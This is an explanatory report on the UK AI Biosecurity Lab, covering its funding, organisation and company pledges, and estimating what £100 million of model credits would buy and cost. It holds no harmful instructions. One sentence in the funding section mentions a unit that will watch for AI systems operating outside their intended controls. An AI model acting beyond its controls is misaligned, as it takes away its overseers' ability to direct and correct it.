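# OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind commitments to the UK AI Biosecurity Lab

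## What is the AI Biosecurity Lab?

The AI Biosecurity Lab (AIBL, or the Lab) is a planned non-profit organisation in the United Kingdom that will use artificial intelligence to detect and counter biological threats, including natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. The UK government announced the Lab on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, and promised it £100 million ($134 million; Moon, 2026) of public money. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed up to a further £200 million between them. Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, joined as a research partner without a stated sum. All three are frontier AI companies, meaning they build the most capable general AI models.

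The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the Lab's purpose and structure. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published a few hours later on the same Saturday, covers the funding and lists the Lab among the measures that the Chancellor, John Healey, was about to include in his first Budget.

The government's headline figure of up to £300 million combines £100 million of public money with an in-kind commitment from the companies, which is a promise of goods or services at a value the giver sets. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out on the day that the companies' share is not cash. Much of it will be credit for using the companies' models. A customer's software normally reaches such a model through an API (application programming interface), which carries requests to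 the model and lets the company bill for them. The bill depends on how many tokens (units of text about as long as a short word or part of one) go in and come out.

### Why a government wants AI for biosecurity

The Cabinet Office gave two reasons for the Lab. AI can speed up research into diseases and the search for medical countermeasures against biological threats (vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests). But more capable systems also bring new risks and "could lower barriers to harmful activity".

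A model that can work out why a cell culture keeps dying is useful to a vaccine researcher. It may be just as useful to someone who wants to grow a dangerous virus but lacks the years of training this used to require. AI companies use training, filters and monitoring to make their models refuse or restrict dangerous requests, but these safeguards protect the public only if every sufficiently capable model has them and they work. Early warning and ready vaccines help whichever model an attacker used, and they help equally against a natural or accidental outbreak. That is the best argument for spending public money on defence as well as on testing models.

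Researchers who work on defence ask many of the questions that safeguards are meant to block, so the Lab will need trusted access, which lets vetted organisations use models, or less restricted versions of them, that the public cannot use. The drawback is that a lab built to reduce biological risk would then hold some of the capability that worries the government.

Ministers also had an industrial motive. HM Treasury presented the whole package as a way to reduce British dependence on other countries, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned Britain not "to rely entirely on technology built overseas". The Lab only partly fits that aim. It would be a British institution, and one of its partners, Basecamp Research, is a London company that builds AI models of biology, but the two largest commitments by far come from American companies and consist mainly of access to their models.

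### The first two tasks

The Lab's stated mission is to help the UK understand, prevent, detect and respond to biological threats, including those that advances in AI make possible. The Cabinet Office chose earlier detection of emerging threats and faster development of medical countermeasures as the Lab's initial focus.

Detection depends on biosurveillance, the continuous collection and analysis of data to spot outbreaks early. Hospitals report unusual illness, vets report sick animals, and laboratories read the genetic sequences in samples from patients, livestock or sewage. Analysts then have to spot unexpected sequences, or cases rising faster than is normal for the season. AI could sift through far more of this data than human analysts can and pass them the few signals worth investigating.

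Detecting an outbreak days earlier helps because cases grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, a warning twelve days earlier comes three doublings sooner, when there are one eighth as many infected people to find and isolate. Accuracy matters as much as speed, because officials may stop acting on the system's warnings if too many are false alarms.

The second task begins once a threat has been identified. Researchers choose a part of the pathogen to target, design candidate vaccines or drugs, make them, test them in the laboratory and then in people, and apply for approval. The Cabinet Office wants the Lab to speed up discovery, development and testing. An AI model can contribute most directly to the early steps, which consist of reading, prediction and design, because the later ones require laboratory work, manufacturing and human volunteers.

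The Lab's mission includes prevention, but its first two areas of work, detection and countermeasures, do not. Prevention could include better screening of synthetic DNA orders, so that a customer cannot buy the genes of a dangerous virus piece by piece. The choice is defensible for a new organisation because detection and countermeasures also help against natural disease. However, the Lab's first work will deal mostly with existing threats, and less with the lowered barriers that the government cited as a reason for founding it.

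### How the Lab will be organised

The government plans to set up the Lab as an independent non-profit with enough autonomy to move with what the Cabinet Office calls "the speed and focus of a frontier AI–bio company". A body outside the civil service can usually set its own pay, which matters a lot when it competes with AI companies for staff. It can also accept donations. The government intends philanthropic funding to add to the Lab's public funding over time, but it named no donor at launch.

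A scientific advisory committee with members from academia, industry and non-profits will support the Lab. The Cabinet Office promised further details "in due course". The missing details include several that affect the Lab's independence: its exact legal form, who appoints its board, whether the committee can do more than advise, and whether employees of companies that supply the Lab may sit on the committee.

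Four public bodies will work with the Lab. Three of them belong with it to a wider programme, the National AI Biosecurity Initiative:

- The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) monitors infectious disease and other health hazards and leads the response to outbreaks in people.
- The Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA) does similar work for livestock, wildlife and crops, where diseases such as bird flu often appear before they reach humans.
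- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the Ministry of Defence's research arm and studies protection against chemical and biological weapons.

The fourth, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), decides which medicines and vaccines can be sold in the UK. It will prepare for health emergencies with the Lab and draw on the Lab's work when regulating medicines designed with the help of AI. The Lab has reason to work with the MHRA early, because even a vaccine designed in a week would be of little use if the regulator had no agreed way to assess it.

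The Lab is easy to confuse with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the government, including some before release under agreements with the companies. *Spending Review*, a 2025 article in Civil Service World, described AISI as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that studies the capabilities and effects of advanced AI and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks. So AISI might measure how much a model could help someone make a weapon, while the Lab would use a model to find an outbreak or design a vaccine.

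Stan wrote that the Lab would run along the lines of AISI, which is right about its hiring and autonomy. The Cabinet Office itself compared the two on those points. The Lab's legal position is different, because it is to be outside government from the start, whereas AISI began as part of a ministry.

### The public money

The Lab's £100 million is part of the £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. HM Treasury said the other £65 million will strengthen biosurveillance and pay for medical countermeasures against priority pathogens, the microbes that officials consider most threatening. It did not say how the £65 million would be divided among UKHSA, APHA and Dstl.

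The initiative was the largest single item in a package of AI spending. *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the package was worth more than £600 million, and *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) described several of the smaller items.

| Item, as announced on 24 October 2026 | Amount | Purpose |
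|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | £100m for the Lab; £65m for biosurveillance and countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute | £120m extra | Testing and research on advanced AI |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Finding cyber weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | AI agents for cyber defence |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m extra | Investment in UK AI companies |
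| Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme | £60m | Support for the scheme |
| Local AI partnerships | £30m | Help for local businesses and training for workers |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m extra over three years | Research on productivity and jobs |
| UK Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18m | Skills in chip design |

The first four rows, the security programmes, total £415 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) put the total of all listed items at £621 million, so security makes up about two thirds of the package and the Lab about a sixth. By Budget day, 28 October, the total had passed £700 million. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) attributed part of the growth to a new £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will watch for AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. Biosecurity funding had not changed.

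The period the money covers is less clear. The government said the AI Economics Institute's £23 million was for three years, but Stan noted that it gave no period for the Lab's £100 million. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) states that every policy in the Budget is fully funded over the forecast, which runs to 2031–32. This general assurance concerns whether the government can pay, not how much the Lab may spend in a given year.

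The Lab's annual budget depends heavily on how long its £100 million has to last. Before the extra £120 million for AISI, DSIT's research spending plans gave AISI £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in all. Spread over the same four years, the Lab's money would come to £25 million a year, less than half of AISI's original budget. Over two years, it would come to £50 million a year, close to AISI's original budget. A director would need to know which figure is closer before deciding how many scientists to hire on permanent contracts.

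The wider research budget is also tightening. Coe (2026), in *The Budget*, reported that the Chancellor will cut departments' capital budgets by 1% from 2027–28 to 2029–30 to help pay for defence, on top of an earlier 1% cut. Research and development counts as capital in the national accounts. DSIT no longer exists, and most research funding is now the responsibility of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which has a capital allocation of £62 billion over four years. Coe estimated that the two cuts together would leave that department with around £1 billion less, and did not expect it to be clear where the cuts will fall until the 2027 spending review.

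Whether any of this affects the Lab depends on which department is funding the £100 million. The Cabinet Office did not specify, and responsibility for AI policy does not settle the question, because the government published Narayan's 12 October speech on AI and security at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, under the names of both the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department. Departments seldom make their first cuts to a new programme that a minister has publicly backed, but the Lab could still start more slowly, or grow less, than the announcement implied.

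### Progress since October

At launch the Lab had a mission and a budget but, as Stan observed, no named director, site or start date. The choice of site will partly determine what kind of organisation it is. With its own high-containment rooms, the Lab could handle dangerous pathogens itself. A team of programmers and biologists in an office would cost much less to run, but would depend on UKHSA, Dstl or a university to test its ideas on real samples.

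No public information appears to have filled any of the three gaps by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of delay, because six weeks is a short time to set up an organisation and appoint its head. The first details could also appear in a job advertisement or a minister's written answer in Parliament without any press coverage.

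## What exactly did each company promise?

In the Cabinet Office announcement, the government described the promises of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research in one sentence each. Phrases such as "up to" or "will look to" therefore make a large difference to what a company has agreed to do.

| Company | What it would give | Stated value | Firmness | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
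| OpenAI | Compute and model credits; trusted access to models through Rosalind Biodefense | £100m | "will provide" | Split between compute and model use; which models count as "relevant" |
| Anthropic | Model credits, trusted access, dedicated technical support | Up to £100m | "will provide", with a maximum but no minimum | What determines the final amount; how many people will give support |
| Google DeepMind | Joint research; possible access to Gemini and science models | None | "will partner" on research; "will look to provide" access | Research topics; staff time; which science models, and when |
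| Basecamp Research | Access to its AI-biology models, capabilities and expertise | None | "will provide" | Which models; how much use and staff time |

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's promise is the firmest of the four because the company says it "will provide" a fixed sum. Anthropic also says it "will provide" money, but "up to" sets a maximum without a minimum. On a literal reading, Anthropic could give £10 million and still keep its promise. Even if OpenAI delivers in full, the companies' total is therefore between £100 million and £200 million, and the headline figure of up to £300 million could be little more than £200 million.

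Anthropic may have promised "up to" £100 million because nobody can predict how much a laboratory without staff will use. In that case, Anthropic would cover whatever the Lab needs until the bill reaches £100 million, and the Lab would control the amount. But the phrase would also fit an agreement in which Anthropic releases credits in stages and decides after each stage whether to continue, which would leave Anthropic in control.

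The two promises may be more similar in practice than they look. Model credits, which the Lab can spend only on the issuing company's models, cost that company very little until the Lab uses them. If the Lab used £30 million of OpenAI's £100 million in credits and the rest expired, OpenAI would have provided only £30 million in services. A fixed sum is better than a ceiling only if the Lab has the time, staff and projects to use it.

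OpenAI's offer includes "compute" as well as model credits. Model credits pay for answers from a finished model, while compute is time on the machines themselves, which a laboratory might use to train a model on its own data or to run another organisation's model. If the Lab can run any model on OpenAI's compute, including Basecamp's, this could be the most flexible part of any company's offer. If the Lab can use it only to adapt OpenAI's own models, it is much closer to an ordinary model credit. The Cabinet Office did not explain which of these it meant, or how much of the £100 million is compute.

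The promise of access to OpenAI's "most capable relevant models" is also vague. The Lab will get this access through Rosalind Biodefense, a programme that OpenAI started months before the government announced the Lab. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes sponsored access to one model, GPT-Rosalind, which the company built for life sciences research, but the Cabinet Office wrote of "models". OpenAI may have since widened the programme, for the Lab or more generally, or the government may have described it loosely. It is also unclear whether OpenAI or the Lab decides which models are relevant.

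Of the two large donors, only Anthropic explicitly promised staff time, in the form of "dedicated technical support". "Dedicated" suggests engineers assigned to the Lab rather than a help desk open to any large customer. Engineers who know where a model tends to fail could save a new organisation months of trial and error, but the phrase would also cover one account manager who answers emails. OpenAI may offer something similar, since it promised "launch support" to developers in the Rosalind programme, but the Cabinet Office did not list such support among OpenAI's commitments to the Lab.

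### Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research

Google DeepMind made two promises of different strength. It definitely committed to research, saying its scientists and biosecurity experts "will partner" with the Lab, although one joint paper might be enough to satisfy this. The company also said it "will look to provide" trusted access to its models, which commits it only to try. It could withhold a particular model after a safety review without breaking any promise. Stan accurately reported that DeepMind "may" give access.

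The access would cover Gemini, Google's general model, and "specialised science models" that the Cabinet Office did not name. DeepMind's best-known science model is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes that help researchers choose where on a virus a vaccine or drug should act. DeepMind's contribution has no stated sum, so outsiders cannot compare it with the others or tell later whether the company fell short. It is not necessarily the smallest, because a few experienced scientists working with the Lab for several years could matter more to its results than tens of millions of pounds in credits that the Lab struggles to use.

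Basecamp Research made a firmer promise about its models than DeepMind did. It "will provide" access to them, along with its capabilities and technical expertise, for use on "priority biosecurity challenges". Basecamp also stated no monetary value for its contribution. HM Treasury listed both companies under "partnerships", separately from the £200 million, so neither adds to that figure.

Basecamp's part also matters because AI-biology models work directly with data such as genetic sequences, whereas general models such as Claude and Gemini work mainly with text, computer code and images. The Lab will probably want both. For example, it could use a biology model to propose a protein and a general model to search the literature and write the analysis software. Basecamp's contribution does the most for ministers' aim of relying less on foreign technology, but it is one of the two that nobody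 has put a value on.

### Are access and support part of the £100 million?

The Cabinet Office listed the large commitments as compute, model credits, trusted access and technical support. Six hours later that morning, HM Treasury instead described the whole amount as "up to £200 million in AI model credits".

If the Treasury's description is exact, both sums would consist entirely of credits, and the Lab would get access and support on top, which is the better deal for it. The Cabinet Office's sentence about OpenAI fits that reading fairly well, because the £100 million seems to cover only the credits, with trusted access as a second item. Its sentence about Anthropic doesn't fit, because the sum comes first and is followed by a single list of credits, access and support, so "up to £100 million" most naturally covers all three.

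Counting staff time could substantially reduce the amount left for using the models. If Anthropic assigned ten engineers to the Lab and valued their time at £500,000 a year each, that would come to £20 million over four years, a fifth of the maximum, and would leave at most £80 million for using the models. Trusted access is even harder to value because permissions of this kind have no published price, so a company that wanted to count access towards its total could choose almost any figure.

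The Treasury's wording is only weak evidence because it leaves out OpenAI's compute, so it is evidently a summary. Credits probably make up most of both sums on either reading. The main uncertainties are how OpenAI will divide the money between compute and model use, and whether staff time reduces Anthropic's credits.

It is unclear how much of OpenAI's commitment is new. *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, the application form for OpenAI's scheme, offers "free GPT‑Rosalind API use" and invites non-profit and government-affiliated teams to apply. OpenAI opened the programme to qualified applicants worldwide. The Lab, a British non-profit working on early detection and medical countermeasures, could have applied without a special agreement. If the £100 million includes GPT-Rosalind at its normal price, part of the commitment is a service OpenAI already gives away to others.

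The commitment still has value. On the form, OpenAI asks applicants what they could achieve with different levels of funding, which suggests that it limits how much each project receives. It can also turn applicants down. The Lab, by contrast, has a public promise of a place and a very large allowance. The Lab might have obtained access anyway, so the new part is probably the amount and the greater certainty.

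### Why the pledges are not funding

OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the Lab's support is not cash, unlike the government's, but some early coverage blurred this difference. Tech.eu's *UK government launches AI Biosecurity Lab to tackle emerging biological threats* (2026) said in its opening summary that the Lab "will receive funding from" the government, OpenAI and Anthropic, which is wrong, or at least misleading, about the two companies. The Lab could not use Anthropic's credits to pay a virologist, rent a building or buy time on an OpenAI model.

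The Cabinet Office introduced the Lab as having "up to £300mn of government funding and company commitments", which a reporter can easily and mistakenly shorten to £300 million of funding.

The £300 million total is a poor guide to what the Lab can do, because £200 million of it is credits, which the Lab presumably cannot exchange for cash. The Lab could buy credits with its £100 million of public money, so credits are worth at most their face value to it, and usually less. Suppose the Lab had received all £300 million in cash and chosen to spend £40 million of it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The first £40 million of credits would then be worth about as much to it as cash. The other £160 million would still be useful, but it would pay for work that the Lab had ranked below salaries, equipment and experiments.

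If the companies normally make a profit, serving a request costs them less than the price they put on it. A clearer headline would have been £100 million in public money, plus services that OpenAI and Anthropic value at up to £200 million.

OpenAI has offered money and credits separately in other biosecurity work. Scientific American reported that the company committed a total of $1 million to a set of grants and separately made each recipient eligible for up to $1 million in API credits. One recipient, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, planned to use its credits to label information for an effort to monitor the misuse of AI to make biological weapons. Even if there were only two recipients, the credits on offer would have a face value of up to $2 million, twice the grant money. OpenAI evidently offered credits much more freely than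 cash, which is a good reason not to add the two together.

Large offers of this kind are becoming common in Britain. Stan noted that Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI companies use, had pledged $250 million to UK AI safety research earlier in October, also in computing power instead of cash.

### Terms that the government did not publish

The Cabinet Office's announcement contains no quotation from any of the four companies. It also does not mention a contract or a memorandum of understanding, which is a written statement of shared intentions that normally has no legal force. A signed document may still exist. The companies presumably approved the wording, since governments rarely announce a gift of this size without the giver's consent, and the lawyers may have agreed much more than the press office released. But anyone who relies on the announcement alone cannot answer several basic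 questions:

- How long do the commitments last, and when do they start? £100 million of credits over two years would allow five times as much use each year as the same sum over ten. If the period began on 24 October, the Lab could lose months before its first scientist logs in.
- Do unused credits expire? An expiry date could push the Lab to spend quickly on low-value work, or to lose much of the commitment while it is still hiring.
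- Which models can the Lab use? A commitment limited to the models of October 2026 would soon look dated. One that includes later models would be worth more, but the companies might want to assess each new model before the Lab gets it.
- What price applies? The companies could charge the Lab's balance at list price (the published price before discounts) or at the lower price that a large customer might negotiate. They stated their commitments in pounds but publish prices in dollars, so a fall in the pound could also reduce how much the Lab can use.
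- Can partners use the credits? The Lab would need permission to share its balance with UKHSA or a university, and each partner might need its own approval for trusted access.
- What do the companies ask for in return? They might want a say in what the Lab publishes, the right to learn from its data, or a share in discoveries. OpenAI expects projects in its Rosalind programme to be shared for "maximal public benefit", which suits most health research but could be awkward for findings that would also help an attacker.
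- What happens if a company does not deliver? The announcement sets no deadline or minimum, and describes no penalty and no procedure for settling a dispute.

The last of these depends on whether there is a binding agreement, and with whom. English courts do not normally enforce a promise of a gift. The companies would have to make the promise in a deed, a formal document that binds the signer even without payment, or get something in return, as in an ordinary contract. The Lab may not have been able to sign anything in October, because an organisation cannot be party to a contract before it legally exists. Until the Lab has a legal form and a board, any binding promise would probably have to be to the government, which would need a way to pass the benefit to the Lab.

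## What is a model credit, and what would £100 million of credits buy?

A model credit is a prepaid or donated balance that falls each time a customer sends a request to an AI company's model. The terms of the Lab's credits are unknown, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish standard credit terms. These are the best guide to what the Lab would get if nobody negotiated better terms.

At list prices in early December 2026, £100 million (about $134 million at the rate Moon used) would buy roughly 9 trillion tokens from either company's best widely available model. A laboratory of 150 people would have to use AI very heavily to spend that much in four years. Under the standard terms, it would have only one year to use the credits.

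### How a credit is issued, spent and lost

The company first adds a sum to the customer's account. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell credits in advance and also give some away. Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) let it offer free "Promotional Credits" at its discretion, and OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) include a similar category. The Lab's credits would probably fall into these categories unless a separate agreement gave them another status. OpenAI's promotional credits do not cover sales taxes, so the Lab would need cash for any tax due.

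The balance then falls as the Lab's software sends requests. For each request, the company counts three kinds of token. Input tokens are everything the model reads, such as a question and the documents attached to it. Output tokens are everything it writes. Cached input is text that the model has read recently and the company has kept ready for reuse, and it costs far less than new input. OpenAI gives the formula in its price list for large business customers:

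cost = (input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens, $0.40 per million cached tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). Suppose a scientist sends it 50,000 tokens of research papers and receives an answer of 5,000 tokens. The papers cost 40 cents and the answer costs 20 cents, so the credit balance falls by 60 cents. A follow-up question about the same papers, with an answer of the same length, costs about 22 cents because the papers are already in the cache. This example leaves out what OpenAI charges for putting text into the cache.

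Output costs five times as much as input because it takes more computing work. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) explains that a model reads a whole prompt in one pass but writes one token at a time, and the chips have to read the entire model from memory again for every token. Asking a model to reason for longer doesn't change OpenAI's price per token, but it can raise the bill because the model produces more tokens.

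AI companies also cap how many requests or tokens an account can send each minute, so that no single customer overloads the service. To spend £100 million evenly over four years, the Lab would have to process about 4.4 million tokens a minute, day and night. Spending it in one year would take nearly 18 million a minute. If a company kept the Lab on an ordinary customer's cap, the Lab might be unable to use much of its credit.

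Any credits the Lab does not use eventually expire. Anthropic's promotional credits last until a date the company sets when it issues them, or for one year if it sets none. OpenAI's standard period is also one year. A customer that closes its Anthropic account loses its credits, and OpenAI can suspend a customer's credits along with their access. Neither company lets customers exchange credits for money or transfer them to anyone else.

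A one-year limit would be a serious problem if a company issued all £100 million at once. The companies could easily avoid this by issuing £25 million a year for four years, or by setting a later expiry date at the outset. They would be wise to settle this early, because Anthropic's *How do I pay for my API usage* rules out any later extension for credits that customers buy. Anthropic also bills some organisations monthly for what they have already used, so it could instead cancel the Lab's bills until they totalled £100 million, which would leave no balance to expire.

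The standard terms ban transfers of credits, so partners such as UKHSA could not spend the Lab's credits through their own accounts. The Lab could run the analysis for UKHSA instead, but UKHSA would then have to share its data, which may be difficult if the data come from patients.

OpenAI can also change its standard terms at any time by posting a new version on its website. This is a good reason to want a separate agreement for a commitment that may last several years.

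### How compute credits differ

Compute credits let a user rent chips by the hour and choose what to run on them. The user pays the same whether or not the chips are in use, and needs engineers to keep the software running. Model credits are much more convenient for a small team because the AI company looks after the machines and the Lab pays only when it sends a request.

In exchange for this convenience, the Lab would have less control over the model. For example, according to TrustList, GPT-6.2 Astra does not support fine-tuning, which is the further training of a finished model on a customer's own examples. To train a model on British disease records, the Lab would need compute and a different model.

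The Lab may not be able to switch between compute credits and model credits. OpenAI's standard credits work only with the service they were issued for, so the Lab could not spend unused compute credits on model use unless its agreement allowed it.

The same rule probably limits where the Lab can use a model. In mid-November, *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the comparison site ModelIndex, listed eight providers of Astra. They included Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which charged the same basic price as OpenAI. A partner that already kept its data with Microsoft could pay cash to use Astra there, but the Lab's OpenAI credits probably wouldn't work there.

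### What £100 million buys at list prices

The number of tokens depends on the mix of input and output, because their prices are so different:

tokens = value of the credits ÷ blended price per token

The blended price is the average price per token, weighted by the share of each kind of token used. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Astra. If 80% of the tokens are new input and 20% are output, the blended price is (0.8 × $8) + (0.2 × $40) = $14.40 per million. At that price, $134 million buys 9.3 trillion tokens.

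An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with little human help, uses a different mix of tokens. It rereads its instructions and earlier work at each step, so most of its tokens may be cached input. The table therefore includes a second mix of 90% cached input, 8% new input and 2% output. Both mixes are assumptions, and the second slightly overstates what the credits would buy because it leaves out the charge for putting text into the cache.

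| Model | Price per million tokens (input / cached / output) | Tokens for $134m, mostly new input | Tokens for $134m, mostly cached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $0.20 / $40 | 9.3 trillion | 83 trillion |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $0.40 / $40 | 9.3 trillion | 74 trillion |
| GPT-6 Rosalind Research | $15 / $1.50 / $75 | 5.0 trillion | 33 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research | $5 / $0.50 / $25 | 14.9 trillion | 99 trillion |

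The prices of the two Rosalind models come from OpenAI's list for large business customers. These rows may be more relevant, because the Lab will get its OpenAI access through Rosalind Biodefense. The newer Rosalind model costs nearly twice as much as Astra.

Even the smallest figure in the table is very large. In the first mix, the Lab could have Fable read 7.4 trillion tokens of new input, or about 740 million research papers of 10,000 tokens each. Biologists have written far fewer. The Lab could therefore afford to have Fable read the whole scientific literature, and would spend most of its credits on long tasks in which agents write code, analyse data and check their own results.

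Some choices would change these totals. Batch processing, in which OpenAI returns answers later, halves the price of Astra. It would suit overnight analysis of sewage samples, though perhaps not an urgent outbreak investigation. Fast mode doubles the price. A request with more than 272,000 input tokens, which a large set of genetic sequences could reach, costs twice as much for input and one and a half times as much for output. OpenAI's business price list also adds 10% for processing data in a chosen region. If the Lab had to pay this surcharge on all its usage, £100 million would buy as much as about £91 million does without it.

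The table also assumes that the Lab gets answers from the model it chose. Fable 5.2's safeguards pass many biology queries to Opus 5, a less capable model, unless Anthropic has approved the user for adjusted safeguards. When Anthropic launched the original Fable 5 in June 2026, customers paid the Fable price even for the roughly 5% of queries that an older model answered, according to Romão's *Claude Fable 5 Pricing*. If Anthropic still bills this way, a biosecurity laboratory without that approval would often pay the Fable price for answers from Opus 5.

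### From tokens to hours of work

Trillions of tokens are easier to picture as agent-hours. Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. An agent-hour is therefore about 190,000 output tokens if the model never pauses. Fable 5.2 may be faster or slower, but this is a reasonable starting point.

With four new input tokens for every output token, as in the first mix, an hour of continuous work at Fable 5.2's prices would cost:

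(0.19 million × $40) + (0.76 million × $8) = about $13.70

At this rate, £100 million would buy about 9.8 million agent-hours. The mostly cached mix gives a similar figure, 8.7 million, because the money buys nine times as many tokens but the agent also reads far more of them each hour.

Reports from users suggest much higher costs. Romão wrote that early adopters of Fable 5 were paying $200 to $400 an hour for agents working in a loop. Fable 5.2 is 20% cheaper per token, so the same work would now cost $160 to $320 an hour, and £100 million would buy about 420,000 to 840,000 hours. Romão's evidence is weak because it comes from unnamed users, and the article appeared on the blog of CostLens, a company that tracks AI spending and has reason to draw attention to large bills.

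Still, the higher cost may be closer to what the Lab would pay for its hardest work. The $13.70 estimate covers one model writing one stream of text, but a demanding task often involves several copies working in parallel. Anthropic states that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. Running that many for an hour could cost thousands of dollars, though an agent that spends most of the hour waiting for a program to finish would cost very little.

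A full-time employee works about 1,700 hours a year, so £100 million of credits would match between 250 and 5,800 years of one person's work. This compares only hours, not the quality of the work. An agent can finish some analyses much faster than a person, but it can also spend all night working from a mistake that a colleague would have noticed in a minute.

### Spending per person

Assuming 150 employees and four years, since the government has announced neither figure, and counting the full £200 million from both companies, the calculation is:

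£200 million ÷ (150 people × 4 years) = about £333,000 per person per year

This is very high. If the Lab's £100 million of public money also lasted four years, it would provide £167,000 per person per year for salaries, buildings, equipment and experiments, which is half the amount available per person for AI models.

With 220 working days a year, £333,000 comes to about £1,500, or $2,000, per person per day. To spend that, every employee, including finance and human resources staff, would have to run one of Romão's expensive agent loops for 6 to 13 hours each working day. If agents cost $13.70 an hour, each employee would have to run about six of them 24 hours a day.

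A group that used agents to design thousands of proteins and check each one could easily spend far more than its share, but the average would be difficult to reach, especially in the first year. The figure also depends heavily on the assumptions. It would be £1 million per person per year with 50 employees, and about £133,000 with 300 employees over five years.

### What the credits would cost the companies

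What a company loses by giving away £100 million of model use depends on its gross margin, the share of the price left after the direct costs of providing the service:

cost = value × (1 − gross margin)

PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. On that estimate, £100 million of credits would cost Anthropic about £56 million if the Lab used all of them.

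PitchBook made its estimate before Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing, and later figures suggest that the cost is lower. Sacra, a research firm, calculated that Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its spending on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third, so this spending took up 48% and then 58% of revenue. Sacra warned that these ratios do not show gross margin, because the spending covers more than answering customers' requests. Given that extra spending, £100 million of credits would cost Anthropic at most £48 million at the second quarter's ratio and £58 million at the third's, unless it has large direct costs besides computing.

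Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a much higher margin in its headline. If 85% is the margin on answering requests alone, the same credits would cost Anthropic only £15 million. This could be consistent with Sacra's ratio, since AI companies also use a lot of computing to train new models. The cost could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about £15 million to just under £60 million.

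Anthropic's overall profit margin would overstate what the credits cost it to provide. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, which would imply a cost of £89 million for £100 million of credits. But an operating margin also includes the costs of research, salaries and marketing, most of which Anthropic would pay whether or not it helped the Lab.

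These figures are averages, and the cost of serving one extra customer can be very different. PitchBook noted that the cost depends on how busy the machines are, because providers process many requests together. If the Lab's requests used spare capacity at night, they would cost Anthropic almost nothing. If Anthropic was short of chips, the requests could displace those of paying customers, and the cost would approach the full list price. Anthropic seems to have been short of capacity recently. According to Sacra, the company blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

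These estimates are for Anthropic, and OpenAI's margin could be higher or lower. The compute in OpenAI's promise may also cost it more per pound, because raw computing time usually carries a lower margin than use of a finished model.

Either company can easily afford the gift. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so the full list value of its commitment to the Lab equals about 18 hours of sales. Credits cost AI companies less than their list value, which also helps explain why the companies offer them more freely than cash.

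### Why the same sum could buy more or less later

Prices for the best models are falling. Anthropic cut the price of its top public model by a fifth when it replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model at $10 and $50 per million tokens, so the move to GPT-6.2 Astra the same month also cut the price by a fifth. Prices fell more steeply earlier in the year. In June, *Claude Fable 5 Costs Double Opus But Stays Free Until June 22* reported Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 cost less than half as much as its earlier Mythos Preview.

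After a 20% price cut, the same sum buys 25% more tokens. If prices fell by 20% every year and the Lab spent £25 million a year for four years, it would get about 13.4 trillion tokens instead of 9.3 trillion. If prices halved every year, it would get about 35 trillion. The Lab would therefore get more tokens by saving its credits for later, but a short expiry date would prevent it from doing so.

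Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same job. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. However, users tend to give better models harder and longer tasks, so the bill may not fall.

Specialised models have not become cheaper in the same way. GPT-6 Rosalind Research, OpenAI's newest life sciences model, costs three times as much per token as GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research. The Lab's £100 million would buy 15 trillion tokens at the older model's price but only 5 trillion at the newer one's. The newer model may well be worth the difference, but the Lab cannot assume that its credits will buy more tokens each year.

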